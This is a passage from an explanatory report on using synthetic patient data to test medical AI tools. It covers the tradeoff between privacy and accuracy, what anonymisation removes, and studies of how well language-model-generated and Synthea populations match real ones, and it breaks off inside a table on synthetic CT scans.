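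A Boston University lecture lists another property that matters for synthetic patients, resilience to post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does with a private output can weaken the privacy guarantee. A developer can therefore draw a million cases from a finished private generator without further privacy loss, although training a new version on the same patients uses more of the privacy budget.

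The other property, group privacy, concerns several records at once. If a patient has 20 visits in the source data and the procedure protects each visit separately, the patient's effective ε is 20 times as high. Treating the whole history as one record avoids this but requires more noise.

### Noisy tables and noisy training

Some private generators build tables of how often small sets of characteristics occur together, add noise to the counts, and fit a joint model to the result. PrivBayes uses a Bayesian network as the joint model. AIM, the method Ghasemizade and colleagues used, works in rounds and concentrates on relationships the developer has marked as important. The developer can calculate how much noise each table contains, but relationships that no table covers may disappear.

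Private training adds noise while a neural network is learning. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the program works out how each record would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a batch, adds noise to the total and updates the model. Each update uses some of the privacy budget. In a generative adversarial network, only the discriminator sees real records, so only its training needs noise.

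A developer who uses private training has to estimate the error for transplant patients by generating synthetic patients and counting the transplant patients among them, because she can't look up the likely error in a table. Private training also shrinks the changes that individual records make to the model. This tends to affect unusual records most, because a model trained mostly on ordinary patients would otherwise change most in response to unusual ones.

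### Measured losses in health data

Ghasemizade and colleagues applied AIM to data from a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont. The students wore rings that measured sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys about stress and other topics. The team created synthetic data with different values of ε and repeated two analyses. One predicted stress from 12 survey answers, with R² measuring the share of variation in stress that the model explained. The other estimated how a student's stress score changed with each hour of sleep above the student's own average.

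| Data | R² for predicting stress | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.710 | −0.897 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 0.386 | +0.130 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.606 | −0.028 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 0.680 | −0.316 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 0.693 | −0.214 |
| Synthetic, ε = 20 | 0.641 | −0.944 |

An ε of 1 reversed the effect of sleep, so students appeared more stressed when they slept longer. The team recommends an ε of 5, which kept R² close to its original value but reduced the effect of sleep to about a third of its real size. The results do not improve steadily as the noise decreases, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

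The team also attacked eight records that were easy to link to other data. Even with an ε of 10, the attack did little better than guessing. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and the formal guarantee at that setting still allows a single record to make an output up to 22,000 times as likely.

The loss also depends on the generator. In *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health*, Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda and colleagues (2025) trained five generators without differential privacy and with it, at an ε of 1. One of their three datasets covered 1,540 people with acute myeloid leukaemia. They trained prediction models on either real or synthetic patients, tested both on the same real patients, and measured the difference in accuracy.

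| Generator | Difference without differential privacy (points) | Difference with it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric copula | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Gaussian copula | 8.7 | 29.7 |
| CTGAN | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| TVAE | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Table-diffusion | 5.0 | 12.2 |

The copulas model each characteristic separately and then model how they vary together, while the other three generators are neural networks. The nonparametric copula with differential privacy was more accurate than CTGAN without it, so the choice of generator can affect accuracy more than differential privacy does.

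Differential privacy also gave the nonparametric copula the largest measured benefit, reducing its membership inference risk score from 0.31 to 0.07. The Gaussian copula's score was already zero, so it lost 21 points of accuracy with no measured improvement against that attack. It still gained a guarantee against untested attacks. Hernandez and colleagues used each generator's default settings, so tuning might have reduced some of the accuracy losses.

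### PSyGenTAB and privacy without epsilon

In *PSyGenTAB*, Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid losing accuracy to noise by setting a target for a privacy score. Their program penalises a generator whenever the score falls below the target, and increases the penalty if it stays there. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on duplicates and on the distances between synthetic and real records, so it can miss the same risks as other distance checks. The method has no ε and provides no formal privacy guarantee.

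The team tested the method on eight health datasets and three others. With the sequence model REaLTabFormer, they set a target of 0.8. For the health datasets, the table shows the privacy scores with and without the target, and the balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the classes) of prediction models tested on real patients.

| Dataset | Privacy score, no target | Privacy score, with target | Accuracy, trained on real data | Accuracy, synthetic, no target | Accuracy, synthetic, with target |
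|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Heart failure | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Hypothyroid | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Liver disorders | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Lung cancer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Obesity | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Parkinson's | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

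Only the lung cancer data reached the target, which they had already exceeded without the penalty. The privacy score fell on four of the health datasets. An attack with access to the model's internal values also became more successful on the breast cancer data, with its AUROC rising from 0.58 to 0.96.

Ilaty and colleagues describe models trained on their synthetic data as comparable in accuracy to models trained on real records. This holds for breast cancer and diabetes, but accuracy fell by 19 to 40 points on five of the other datasets. For Parkinson's disease, it was no better than guessing. The generator did about as badly without the privacy target, so most of this loss did not come from privacy protection. Small datasets may be part of the reason, since the Parkinson's data have only 195 records and the heart failure data 299.

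The paper also states that differentially private training reduces accuracy too much for precision medicine. It describes an experiment with DP-SGD but gives no results, so it doesn't show that PSyGenTAB offers a better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

### Which patients the cheaper protections remove

Many data holders rely on simpler measures, such as filtering out rare values and capping extreme ones. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* classes these as safeguards built into the design, separate from formal guarantees and simulated attacks. Filtering leaves a test without patients who have rare values, and capping leaves it without patients who have extreme ones.

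| Protection | What the data holder does | Patients whom the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Deletes records or values that stand out | People with rare diseases or unusual combinations |
| Top-coding | Replaces every value above a limit with the limit | The very old |
| Coarser categories | Replaces exact values with ranges | People just above or below a treatment threshold |
| Removal of outliers | Deletes or caps extreme measurements | The most severely ill |

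Top-coding matters for a tool that recommends drug doses. A common formula for kidney function multiplies by 140 minus the patient's age, so the estimate for a 92-year-old is 20% lower than for an 80-year-old with the same weight and blood result. A tool that recommends the right dose at 80 may recommend too much at 92, and a test built from NHANES ages, which are top-coded at 80, would miss the error.

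Coarser categories hide errors at thresholds. If the data holder replaces all ages from 60 to 69 with 65, evaluators cannot check whether a tool correctly applies a guideline that changes at 65. Capping values can remove an emergency from the data. A hypothetical patient with a potassium level of 7.2 mmol/L, which can stop the heart, would appear to have only a mild abnormality if the program capped potassium at 5.6.

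*A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in the records of 1,727 German patients. All had blood clots in their veins and took an older or newer type of anti-clotting drug along with a drug that acts on platelets. A program widened categories and deleted values or whole records until each patient's protected characteristics matched those of at least one other patient. The team first protected all 39 characteristics, then only the 16 that a risk assessment had flagged as identifying or sensitive. They also made a synthetic version with a generator from MOSTLY AI, a company that took part in the study.

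| | Original | All characteristics protected | Flagged characteristics protected | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,727 | 1,099 | 1,333 | 1,727 |
| Patients on the older drugs | 493 | 218 | 365 | 467 |
| Deaths | 63 | 22 | 31 | 64 |
| Major bleeds | 48 | 3 | 19 | 40 |

Protecting everything removed 36% of the patients, but 65% of the deaths and 94% of the major bleeds. Patients with serious complications probably have more unusual records, and the program could also delete individual values from the records it kept. Only three cases remained for testing whether an AI tool warns of bleeding. Ten of the 20 yes-or-no characteristics that the team compared, mostly other illnesses, also disappeared completely.

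The synthetic version kept far more of these events, but by one measure it covered only 44% of the variety among the original patients. The version in which the program protected only the flagged characteristics covered 86%. Fewer than five of the original patients had a record of obesity, and none of the three protected versions included any patients with one. MOSTLY AI's generator groups rare categories and caps extreme values before training, so even a full-sized synthetic dataset can lack the rarest patients.

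### Secure access or a formal guarantee

In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)*, Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not accept such losses of accuracy in evidence for a medical device. The paper presents the views of an expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, and is not official guidance. The group would put fidelity ahead of suppression, aggregation and differential privacy, and would protect patients by giving only authorised users secure access to the synthetic data.

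A regulator needs to know how a device performs on the people it will serve, including those with rare conditions. If privacy protection removes most patients with bleeding from the test data, the device may look safer than it is. The manufacturer and the regulator can both work under an access agreement, so neither needs a file that is safe to publish.

Advocates of formal guarantees usually have a different use in mind. Ghasemizade and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to download the students' synthetic data, so access controls could not protect it. Raschia (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, argues more generally that protection should hold whatever an attacker knows, because nobody can predict what attackers will know in future. If the clinic publishes a file today, a news story next year might identify the woman with the transplanted heart, and the clinic could not recall the copies.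 Even under secure access, an authorised user may leak the file.

But the strength of a formal privacy guarantee depends on its settings. NIST's March 2025 guidelines for evaluating such guarantees give the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes identification impossible. No finite value of the privacy parameter ε justifies that promise, and a large value may guarantee very little.

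The choice therefore depends mainly on who has to use the cases. For a regulatory submission, the expert group's approach is better because it keeps rare patients in the test. For a public benchmark, the advocates are right that access rules offer no protection. If the developer has only a few records of a rare disease, she cannot both protect those patients strongly and reproduce their characteristics accurately. She could instead ask clinicians to write the rare cases from general knowledge, without using any patient's record.

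### Bringing the tool to the records

If only authorised users may see the synthetic data, it may be simpler to give them secure access to the real records. Halilovic and colleagues recommend using original data, with safeguards, when drawing clinical conclusions from small datasets like theirs. Their patients came from a German database of roughly nine million insured people, which trusted researchers can use for approved projects in a secure processing environment.

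To test an AI tool in such an environment, the developer supplies the software, and staff install it on computers that cannot send data out. The tool processes the real records, and another program scores its answers. Staff then check the results and release only the totals.

Adding noise at this stage has little effect on the score's accuracy. If the tool is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, noise with an ε of 1 typically changes the score by only 0.14 percentage points. A separate score for three transplant patients would still be useless, however. Testing further versions of the tool on the same patients also uses more of the privacy budget.

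Some tests still need synthetic cases, because real records can't provide replies to a chatbot's questions and may not include the emergencies a tester wants to check.

Closed commercial models are harder to test this way because they normally run on their makers' servers, outside the secure environment. The maker could install a copy inside, but might refuse for fear of the model being stolen. The environment would also need enough computing power to run it. A private cloud service might satisfy both sides, but the hospital would have to rely on the provider's assurances about storage and access, as researchers do with MIMIC-IV.

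Even if the maker of a closed model agrees to let a hospital install a copy, that copy may soon differ from the public version, so the hospital would have to repeat the test after each update. Without such an agreement, testers can run only downloadable models on the real records and must use synthetic cases for the closed ones.

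## Whether synthetic populations match real ones

A synthetic population has fidelity if each kind of patient appears about as often as in real life. Reviewers can't judge this by checking case by case for plausibility, which only requires that such a person could exist. A hundred copies of one believable patient would pass that check, but no clinic sees a hundred identical patients. Testers who have to rely on synthetic cases therefore need to compare the whole set with real people.

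### How to compare two populations

A developer can make four comparisons, and a synthetic population may pass some of them and fail others.

| Comparison | What the developer measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distributions | The average, spread and shape of each characteristic | Patients are ten years too young |
| Joint patterns | Correlations, or the share of each combination | Kidney disease is no more common with diabetes than without it |
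| Extremes | The share of patients beyond a clinical limit | Nobody is severely ill |
| Subgroups | The same measures within each sex, age or ethnic group | The data match real men but not real women |

To compare averages, many studies use the standardised mean difference:

|synthetic average − real average| ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation reflects how much patients vary in the two datasets. Dividing by it puts errors in age, weight and blood pressure on the same scale. A value of zero means that the averages are equal, but the distributions can still be completely different. If half of real patients score 0 on a symptom scale and half score 20, a synthetic population in which everyone scores 10 has exactly the right average and no realistic patients.

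Extreme cases need a separate check because they are rare. Removing the most severely ill 1% of patients hardly changes an average, but those may be the patients a tool must not miss.

Developers often train generators on all patients combined, and the resulting synthetic data can misrepresent subgroups. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) gives the example of MIMIC-III, the earlier version of the Boston hospital database, which includes many newborns whose data look very different from those of adults. Researchers know little about how well synthetic data from such generators match any one subgroup.

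### A depression questionnaire answered by language models

The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire on eight symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more out of 24 suggests at least moderate depression. NHANES participants answer the same questions, so researchers can compare simulated answers with those of a representative sample of Americans.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) tested four low-cost language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The models received 120 short profiles, which combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each profile had two versions, one worded like a clinician's intake form and one in the first person. Each model generated 30 sets of answers per version, for a total of 28,800 across all models. Keough prompted the models to give statistically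 likely responses for people of that description in the United States.

Most of the individual answers were coherent. Keough checked them against a rule based on the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, under which a patient with a total of 10 or more should score at least 2 for either low mood or loss of interest. Of the 9,590 answers with totals that high, 257 (2.7%) broke the rule. If the symptom scores had been drawn independently from each model's usual answers, about 10.4% would have broken it. The exception was GLM-4.7, whose rate of 6.2% was no better than chance. A single rule is a narrow test of plausibility, and no clinician reviewed the answers.

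The populations were much less realistic. Keough calculated weighted averages from the 2005 to 2018 NHANES cycles. No public NHANES file includes gender identity, so the comparison covers only the 14,400 answers for cisgender profiles (people whose gender identity matches their sex at birth).

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
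| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The averages were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. The largest error, for the low-income profiles, is partly due to the comparison. Those profiles also mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme, and people on Medicaid report more symptoms than other people with low incomes. When Keough compared the profiles with NHANES participants who had both a low income and Medicaid, the difference fell from 5.5 to 4.2 points.

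Overall, 18.2% of the simulated patients screened positive, with a score of 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. A clinic that planned from the simulated figures would therefore expect more than twice as many positive screens. Part of this gap arises because Keough used equal numbers of profiles at each income level and from each racial group.

The shape of the distribution was also wrong. Among real adults, 77.1% score between 0 and 4 and 15.4% between 5 and 9, but 55.3% of the simulated scores fell between 5 and 9. About one real adult in 170 scores 20 or more, the range for severe depression. At that rate, the 14,400 answers for cisgender profiles should have included about 85 severe scores, but they included none. The full set had 16 severe scores, all for transgender profiles.

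One summary figure is not enough to show that a simulated population matches a real one. DeepSeek-V3 gave 9.4% of its simulated patients a score of 10 or above, which counts as a positive screen, and this is fairly close to the real 7.5%. But only 3.7% of its patients scored between 0 and 4, while 86.9% scored between 5 and 9, the range for mild depression. A developer who checked only the share of positive screens might have accepted this population.

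### Why correcting the averages is not enough

DeepSeek's average was almost five points too high. Subtracting five from every total and replacing negative results with zero would bring the average close to the real one, but it would turn an excess of positive screens into a shortage. Only patients who had originally scored 15 or more would still screen positive, and DeepSeek's scores varied so little that fewer than 5% of patients had scored that high. The correction would also add no severe cases.

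A correction to the average also leaves the relationships between symptoms as they were. If X is the score for fatigue and Y the score for low mood, subtracting a fixed amount from each gives

correlation(X − a, Y − b) = correlation(X, Y).

Suppose the correlation between tiredness and low mood is 0.5 in real patients and 0.1 in synthetic ones. Correcting the average for each symptom leaves the correlation at 0.1. A chatbot that has learned to ask tired patients about their mood would then find fewer depressed patients that way in the test than in real life, even if both averages are accurate.

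Keough found that the pattern of correlations between symptoms differed between simulated groups, even after matching them on severity, and differed most between low-income and high-income profiles. This alone does not show that the patterns are wrong, because real groups may differ too. A comparison with NHANES provides better evidence. Keough fitted a one-factor model, which explains all the correlations between symptoms by a single underlying factor. Its typical mismatch was 0.04 for real adults and 0.09 to 0.13 for the simulated groups. But the result depends on the language model. When the groups were analysed separately, nine of the 12 had an acceptable fit for Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, and none did for the other two language models.

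Correcting separately for income, race and gender would also leave errors for some combinations of these traits. Among high-income profiles, for example, cisgender men scored 0.46 points higher than the separate effects predicted, and transgender women scored 0.39 points lower. These errors are small compared with the original four points.

### How much of the depression gap is real

Keough's 30 answers to one profile are repeated draws from the same description, and 30 real people who fit that description would differ in many ways it doesn't mention. Keough therefore does not compare the spread of the simulated scores with the real spread. The same caution applies to the missing severe cases, because a likely answer for almost any short profile is not severe. But a developer who generates patients from short profiles will still get a test set with no severely depressed patients.

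The size of the error also depends on which real population is used for comparison. The prompt described a clinical assessment, and people who see a doctor tend to have more symptoms than the general public. Keough estimates that primary care patients average 4.6 to 5.6 points, which would reduce the overall error from 4.0 points to between 1.4 and 2.4. This estimate is rough because no published source gives the average for all such patients, so Keough reconstructed it from subgroups.

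NHANES also switched from having interviewers ask the questions, as they did until 2020, to having participants answer on a computer in the 2021–2023 cycle, which makes people more willing to report stigmatized symptoms. The average score rose from 2.98 in the older cycles to 3.97, and the new method may explain some of that rise. Each group's error is about a point smaller when measured against the newest cycle. The smallest error falls from 2.75 to 1.83, so the simulated scores are still too high in every group.

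Keough collected the answers in December 2025 and January 2026 and chose cheap models because developers who need thousands of patients are likely to use them. Some of the models were already old, and the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. When a model answered the same prompt twice, the two total scores fell into different severity categories about a third of the time, so a test set with one answer per profile could change considerably if a developer regenerated it.

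### Synthea against measures of care quality

Synthea takes its rates from written rules, so it should avoid some of these errors. In 2019, *The validity of synthetic clinical data* compared Synthea's ready-made population of 1.2 million Massachusetts residents with published figures on four measures of care quality. COPD, which appears in the table below, is a chronic lung disease.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
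|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date with bowel cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of an admission for COPD | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Same, counting all admissions of people with COPD | 4.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Two of the Synthea figures differ between the paper's abstract and its results table. The abstract gives 63% for screening and 5.7% for the broader COPD measure. The table above uses the figures from the results table.

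Synthea did best on screening, which depends only on whether a patient receives a service, and much worse on what happens to patients afterwards. None of the 207 synthetic patients with a new hip or knee had a complication. If the true rate in Synthea had been 2.9%, the probability of seeing none would have been about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

None of the 241,311 synthetic patients with hypertension had it under control. According to WorldVistA's undated presentation *Issues With Synthea Generated Patient Data for Use in Clinical Quality Measure*, the patients' blood pressure readings did not fall after they started medication. The share of adults with hypertension was still close to the national figure (30.9% against 33.4%). A check on how common the disease was would therefore have missed the problem, and a tool that advises on treatment would have been tested without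 any patients whose treatment worked.

The population also matched Massachusetts well on sex and fairly well on age, but 62.6% of the synthetic adults were obese, compared with 23.3% of real ones. The study suggests that synthetic patients who became obese may never have lost weight again. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that an earlier check by Synthea's own developers found errors in the age at diagnosis, other illnesses and survival of synthetic patients with type 2 diabetes, and in the rates of the disease by racial group.

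These results are now mainly of historical interest. Synthea had 38 disease modules in 2019 and has more than twice as many today. Its *Releases* page lists an updated hypertension module, new demographic data and a new sepsis module in version 2.7.0, and *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used the later version 3.4.0 to generate 23,072 patients. Some Synthea patients today may therefore have controlled blood pressure, but an updated module does not guarantee the correct rate of control. A developer who depends on that rate should repeat the comparison on the version she uses.

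In more recent work, Appenzeller and colleagues, who built the brain tumour module from German registry data, consider Synthea better at producing realistic individual records than at reproducing the statistical properties of populations. Changing the records afterwards can reduce fidelity further. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) examines a set of Synthea patients whose records staff had extended by acting out clinical tasks, such as ordering tests, in a demonstration system. Such staged work can leave too little variety among the patients, too simple a pattern of missing data, and demographic fields cleaner than in real life.

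### Populations built from averages alone

Hospitals that can't share patient records may still be able to share summary statistics, such as averages. In Japan, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, tested whether a language model can generate a realistic patient population from such statistics. They took the records of 1,000 patients who had surgery for a broken hip and calculated summary statistics for 12 characteristics, including age, length of stay, amount of rehabilitation and the Barthel Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how well someone manages daily activities.

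GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each received the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of every numerical characteristic, and the share of patients in each category for the rest. The prompt specified 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships between their characteristics but included no correlations. Each model produced one dataset on 13 September 2026.

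| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean standardised difference in averages | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Mean error in 36 correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Gemini matched the averages almost perfectly and Claude came close. GPT had the largest errors in the averages but the smallest mean error in the correlations, so matching the averages well does not mean a model will match the correlations well.

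Even Gemini's patients did not fully match the real ones. Their Barthel Index on admission had the same mean (15.9) and standard deviation (26.6) as in the real data, but the median was 0 instead of 5, and the top quarter scored above 26 instead of above 15. Gemini had produced too many patients who could do nothing for themselves, and also too many who could do a fair amount.

The correlations show what the models did without guidance.

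| Pair of characteristics | Real | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Barthel Index on admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Age and Barthel Index at discharge | −0.38 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

Patients who stay longer in hospital receive more rehabilitation, but length of stay and amount of rehabilitation were unrelated in Claude's data. As a result, 24 of its 1,000 patients had more rehabilitation than the Japanese payment rules would allow in the time available. All three models exaggerated the link between the timing of surgery and the start of rehabilitation. They may have relied on the textbook sequence of care, which real hospitals follow less strictly, though Momosaki and colleagues did not test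 where the relationships came from.

Many of the real correlations were close to zero, so a mean error of about 0.1 is larger than it sounds. One baseline is a generator that draws every characteristic independently, so that all its correlations are about zero. On the ten correlations printed in the paper, which the team considered clinically relevant, this baseline would have a mean error of 0.27. Claude's mean error was also 0.27, while GPT's was 0.13 and Gemini's 0.11. GPT and Gemini therefore recovered roughly half of the structure they had not been given, while Claude's dataset was no better on these ten pairs than one without any relationships between characteristics.

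The team also used each dataset to fit a model that predicts the Barthel Index at discharge, then applied it to the real patients. A model fitted to real data explained 26% of the variation in their scores. The models fitted to GPT's and Gemini's patients explained 17% and 15%, and the one fitted to Claude's did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Within Claude's own data, the same kind of model explained 63%. Claude's synthetic patients were far more predictable than real ones, and a developer could easily mistake that predictability for a sign of good data.

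The study had only one dataset from each language model, so it can't show which model is generally best. Its real patient records were also unusually complete, because Momosaki and colleagues had to exclude 49% of the otherwise eligible records for missing a body mass index or a Barthel score. The synthetic datasets have no missing values, so they resemble the roughly half of patients with complete records. A tool used in a hospital would have to handle incomplete records too.

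A real chart also contains far more than twelve characteristics, and the task gets harder as the number grows. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) had OpenAI's o1 generate 1,000 intensive-care patients modelled on a US database. They trained a program on these patients to predict death, then tested it on real ones. Its AUROC was 0.82 with five characteristics, 0.81 with ten, 0.69 with 15 and 0.53 with 20, which is hardly better than guessing.

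Lin and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting the model for all 83 characteristics. The two that matched the individual distributions best gave AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.51. A third, with a mismatch about 1.7 times as large, reached 0.62. Matching single characteristics better therefore did not make the patients more useful for prediction. The o1 model is old, and newer models may handle more characteristics, but the hip-fracture results show that relationships between characteristics were still a problem in September 2026.

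### Sex and ethnicity in generated records

If a prompt doesn't specify a patient's sex or ethnicity, the language model fills it in. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested seven older open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families. The models generated 140,000 patient records, 1,000 per model for each of 20 diseases, and the team compared the patients' sex and ethnicity with published US figures.

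Women make up 75.8% of real patients with multiple sclerosis, but 97.3% of those generated by Qwen-14B. Men make up 52.2% of real patients with hypertension, but 95.7% of those generated by Llama 2-13B. Both errors could arise because a model asked for a patient picks the more common sex nearly every time. Each record would then be plausible on its own, but even a small majority among real patients would become almost the whole synthetic population.

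The errors in ethnicity were less consistent. On average across the seven models, the share of Hispanic patients was 11.9 percentage points too low. Yi-6B produced too many White patients and Yi-34B too many Black ones. The average error for Asian patients was only 0.8 points because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Larger models wrote more complete records but tended to have stronger biases, so a developer who chose a model for its complete records could have ended up with a less representative population.

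As with age, stating each patient's sex and ethnicity in the prompt sets each group's share of the cases, but the illness the model writes may still be unrealistic for that group. Keough's profiles all stated the person's race. In NHANES, depression scores average 0.33 points higher for Black adults than for White adults, and 0.24 points higher for Hispanic adults than for White adults. In the simulated answers, both differences were close to zero. Someone who used these answers to look for racial differences in depression would wrongly conclude that there were none.

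For some groups, no one can check the simulated results. For example, the models gave transgender women an average score of 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women. Another federal survey collected both PHQ-8 answers and gender identity in 2022, but NCHS has not released a file that contains both.

### Patient-Zero's claim to match real distributions

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Patient-Zero*. Their system generated 60,000 synthetic patients across 98 diseases without using real records, and they describe the results as aligned with real-world distributions. If they are right, developers could build representative test populations without access to patient data.

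The system first condenses medical reference material on a disease into an outline. A program then draws the patient's age group, sex, ethnicity, income, habits and other attributes from preset distributions and rejects impossible combinations. A language model writes the symptoms and test results to fit, and further checks catch contradictions. Having a program choose the attributes is sensible because it avoids the bias towards the more likely sex that Huang and colleagues found.

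The team compared 200 generated patients with the expected shares for nine attributes and found no statistically significant difference in any. But the expected shares came from 2,000 draws from the system's own preset distributions, so the test shows that the program reproduced its presets. If the presets had twice the real population's share of smokers, the generated patients would too, and they would still pass.

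It is also hard to tell which population the presets describe, because the medical reference material is Chinese but 14.3% of the expected patients are Hispanic. The test used only 200 patients, so it could miss sizeable errors. A share that should be 50% could come out as low as about 43% or as high as about 57% without the difference being statistically significant.

The paper's check of joint patterns used 5,000 generated patients. Hypertension was 6.4 times as common in old, obese patients as in a low-risk group, and liver disease was 9.1 times as common in obese drinkers as in lean non-drinkers. These differences are in the expected direction, but their size could still be wrong, and the paper gives no figures from real patients to compare them with. In the hip-fracture study, all three models got the direction of the link between surgery and rehabilitation right but overstated its strength.

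Physicians also rated Patient-Zero's records as more complete than real ones, at 4.00 out of 5 against 3.15. Lai and colleagues present this as a strength, and it may be one for teaching, but it is a fault in a test population because real charts have gaps. They acknowledge a bias towards idealised cases and, in discussing the alignment test, warn that the results "should not be interpreted as full equivalence to real-world clinical populations". That is a fair reading of the evidence, but a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, which refers to scaling synthetic patients "to Real-World Distributions".

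### How much fidelity a test needs

Many tests do not need a realistic population. If software mixes up two patients' records, for example, it has a fault however common such patients are. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* describes software that combines pregnant women's medical records with readings from wearable sensors. The team tested whether the software could process such data and keep each patient's records together, using 500 synthetic women from Synthea, including 50 with high-risk pregnancies for stress-testing. They state that the synthetic data are not evidence of clinical validity.

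Momosaki and colleagues make a similar distinction for research. They consider synthetic patients good enough for writing and testing analysis code before a team gets access to real data. For estimating a treatment's effect or training a model for patient care, they would want proof that the same analysis of real data gives matching results, including in subgroups.

For tests of an AI tool, the requirements depend on the conclusion that the developer wants to draw.

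| Conclusion | What the synthetic patients need |
|---|---|
| The software can read and process the records | The right fields, codes and formats |
| The tool handles a particular emergency | Plausible cases of that emergency with correct reference answers |
| The tool works equally well for two groups | Enough patients in each group, with illnesses that look as they do in that group |
| The tool is right for a certain share of its users | The combinations, extremes and case mix of the target population |

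The last conclusion is the hardest to support, and reweighting cannot make it valid if severe cases are missing or the relationships within the cases are wrong.

A stress test needs difficult patients, but not in realistic proportions. Keough's 14,400 simulated cisgender patients would be poorly suited both to estimating how common severe depression is and to testing how a chatbot responds to it. Twenty severe cases written by a psychiatrist would make a better stress test, even though they wouldn't resemble any real population.

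## Whether scores on synthetic cases predict performance with real patients

A developer can use a score on synthetic cases to claim that a tool has a particular fault, that it is better than another tool, or that it will be right for a certain share of real patients. Each claim needs different evidence.

A tester can show that a tool has a fault with a case that a real patient could present, a reference answer that clinicians accept, and a failure that recurs when she repeats the test. Showing that a tool has no fault is much harder. A tool that fails in 1% of emergencies has a 5% chance of handling 300 synthetic ones without a mistake, so a perfect score on that test cannot rule out a 1% failure rate. The score also gives no information about kinds of emergency that the test left out.

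A tester who wants to show that tool A is better than tool B has to run both on the same cases, and those cases must inflate both tools' scores by the same amount. Suppose A scores 88% and B 84% on synthetic patients. If both would score 8 points lower with real patients, A is still 4 points ahead. But if A would score 8 points lower and B only 3, B is the better tool, by 81% to 80%.

To predict how often a tool will be right in practice, testers need results from real patients who represent the target population. Synthetic cases can make the prediction more precise, but they can't replace those results.

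### The same models on real and synthetic scans

The most direct evidence comes from medical images. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) tested whether a hospital could use synthetic scans to choose between AI models. They gave five publicly available models single slices from lung scans and asked whether each slice contained a nodule (a small lump that may be cancer), which of the five lobes of the lungs it was in, and how large it was. They tested the models on 85,021 synthetic slices and 26,085 real slices from 7,056 patients.

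The synthetic slices came from an existing dataset. Its makers had placed nodules modelled on real ones into real patients' scans, then used a generative model to redraw each image. They therefore knew the correct answers without asking a radiologist.

Tushar and Rubin compared how the five models ranked on the two sets, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. They ran each task on unmarked slices and on slices with the nodule marked in one of three ways. The last two columns of the table give scores from 0 to 1 on real, unmarked slices.

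| Task | Rank correlation | Best synthetic model also best on real slices | Real score of the model that synthetic slices favoured | Real score of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
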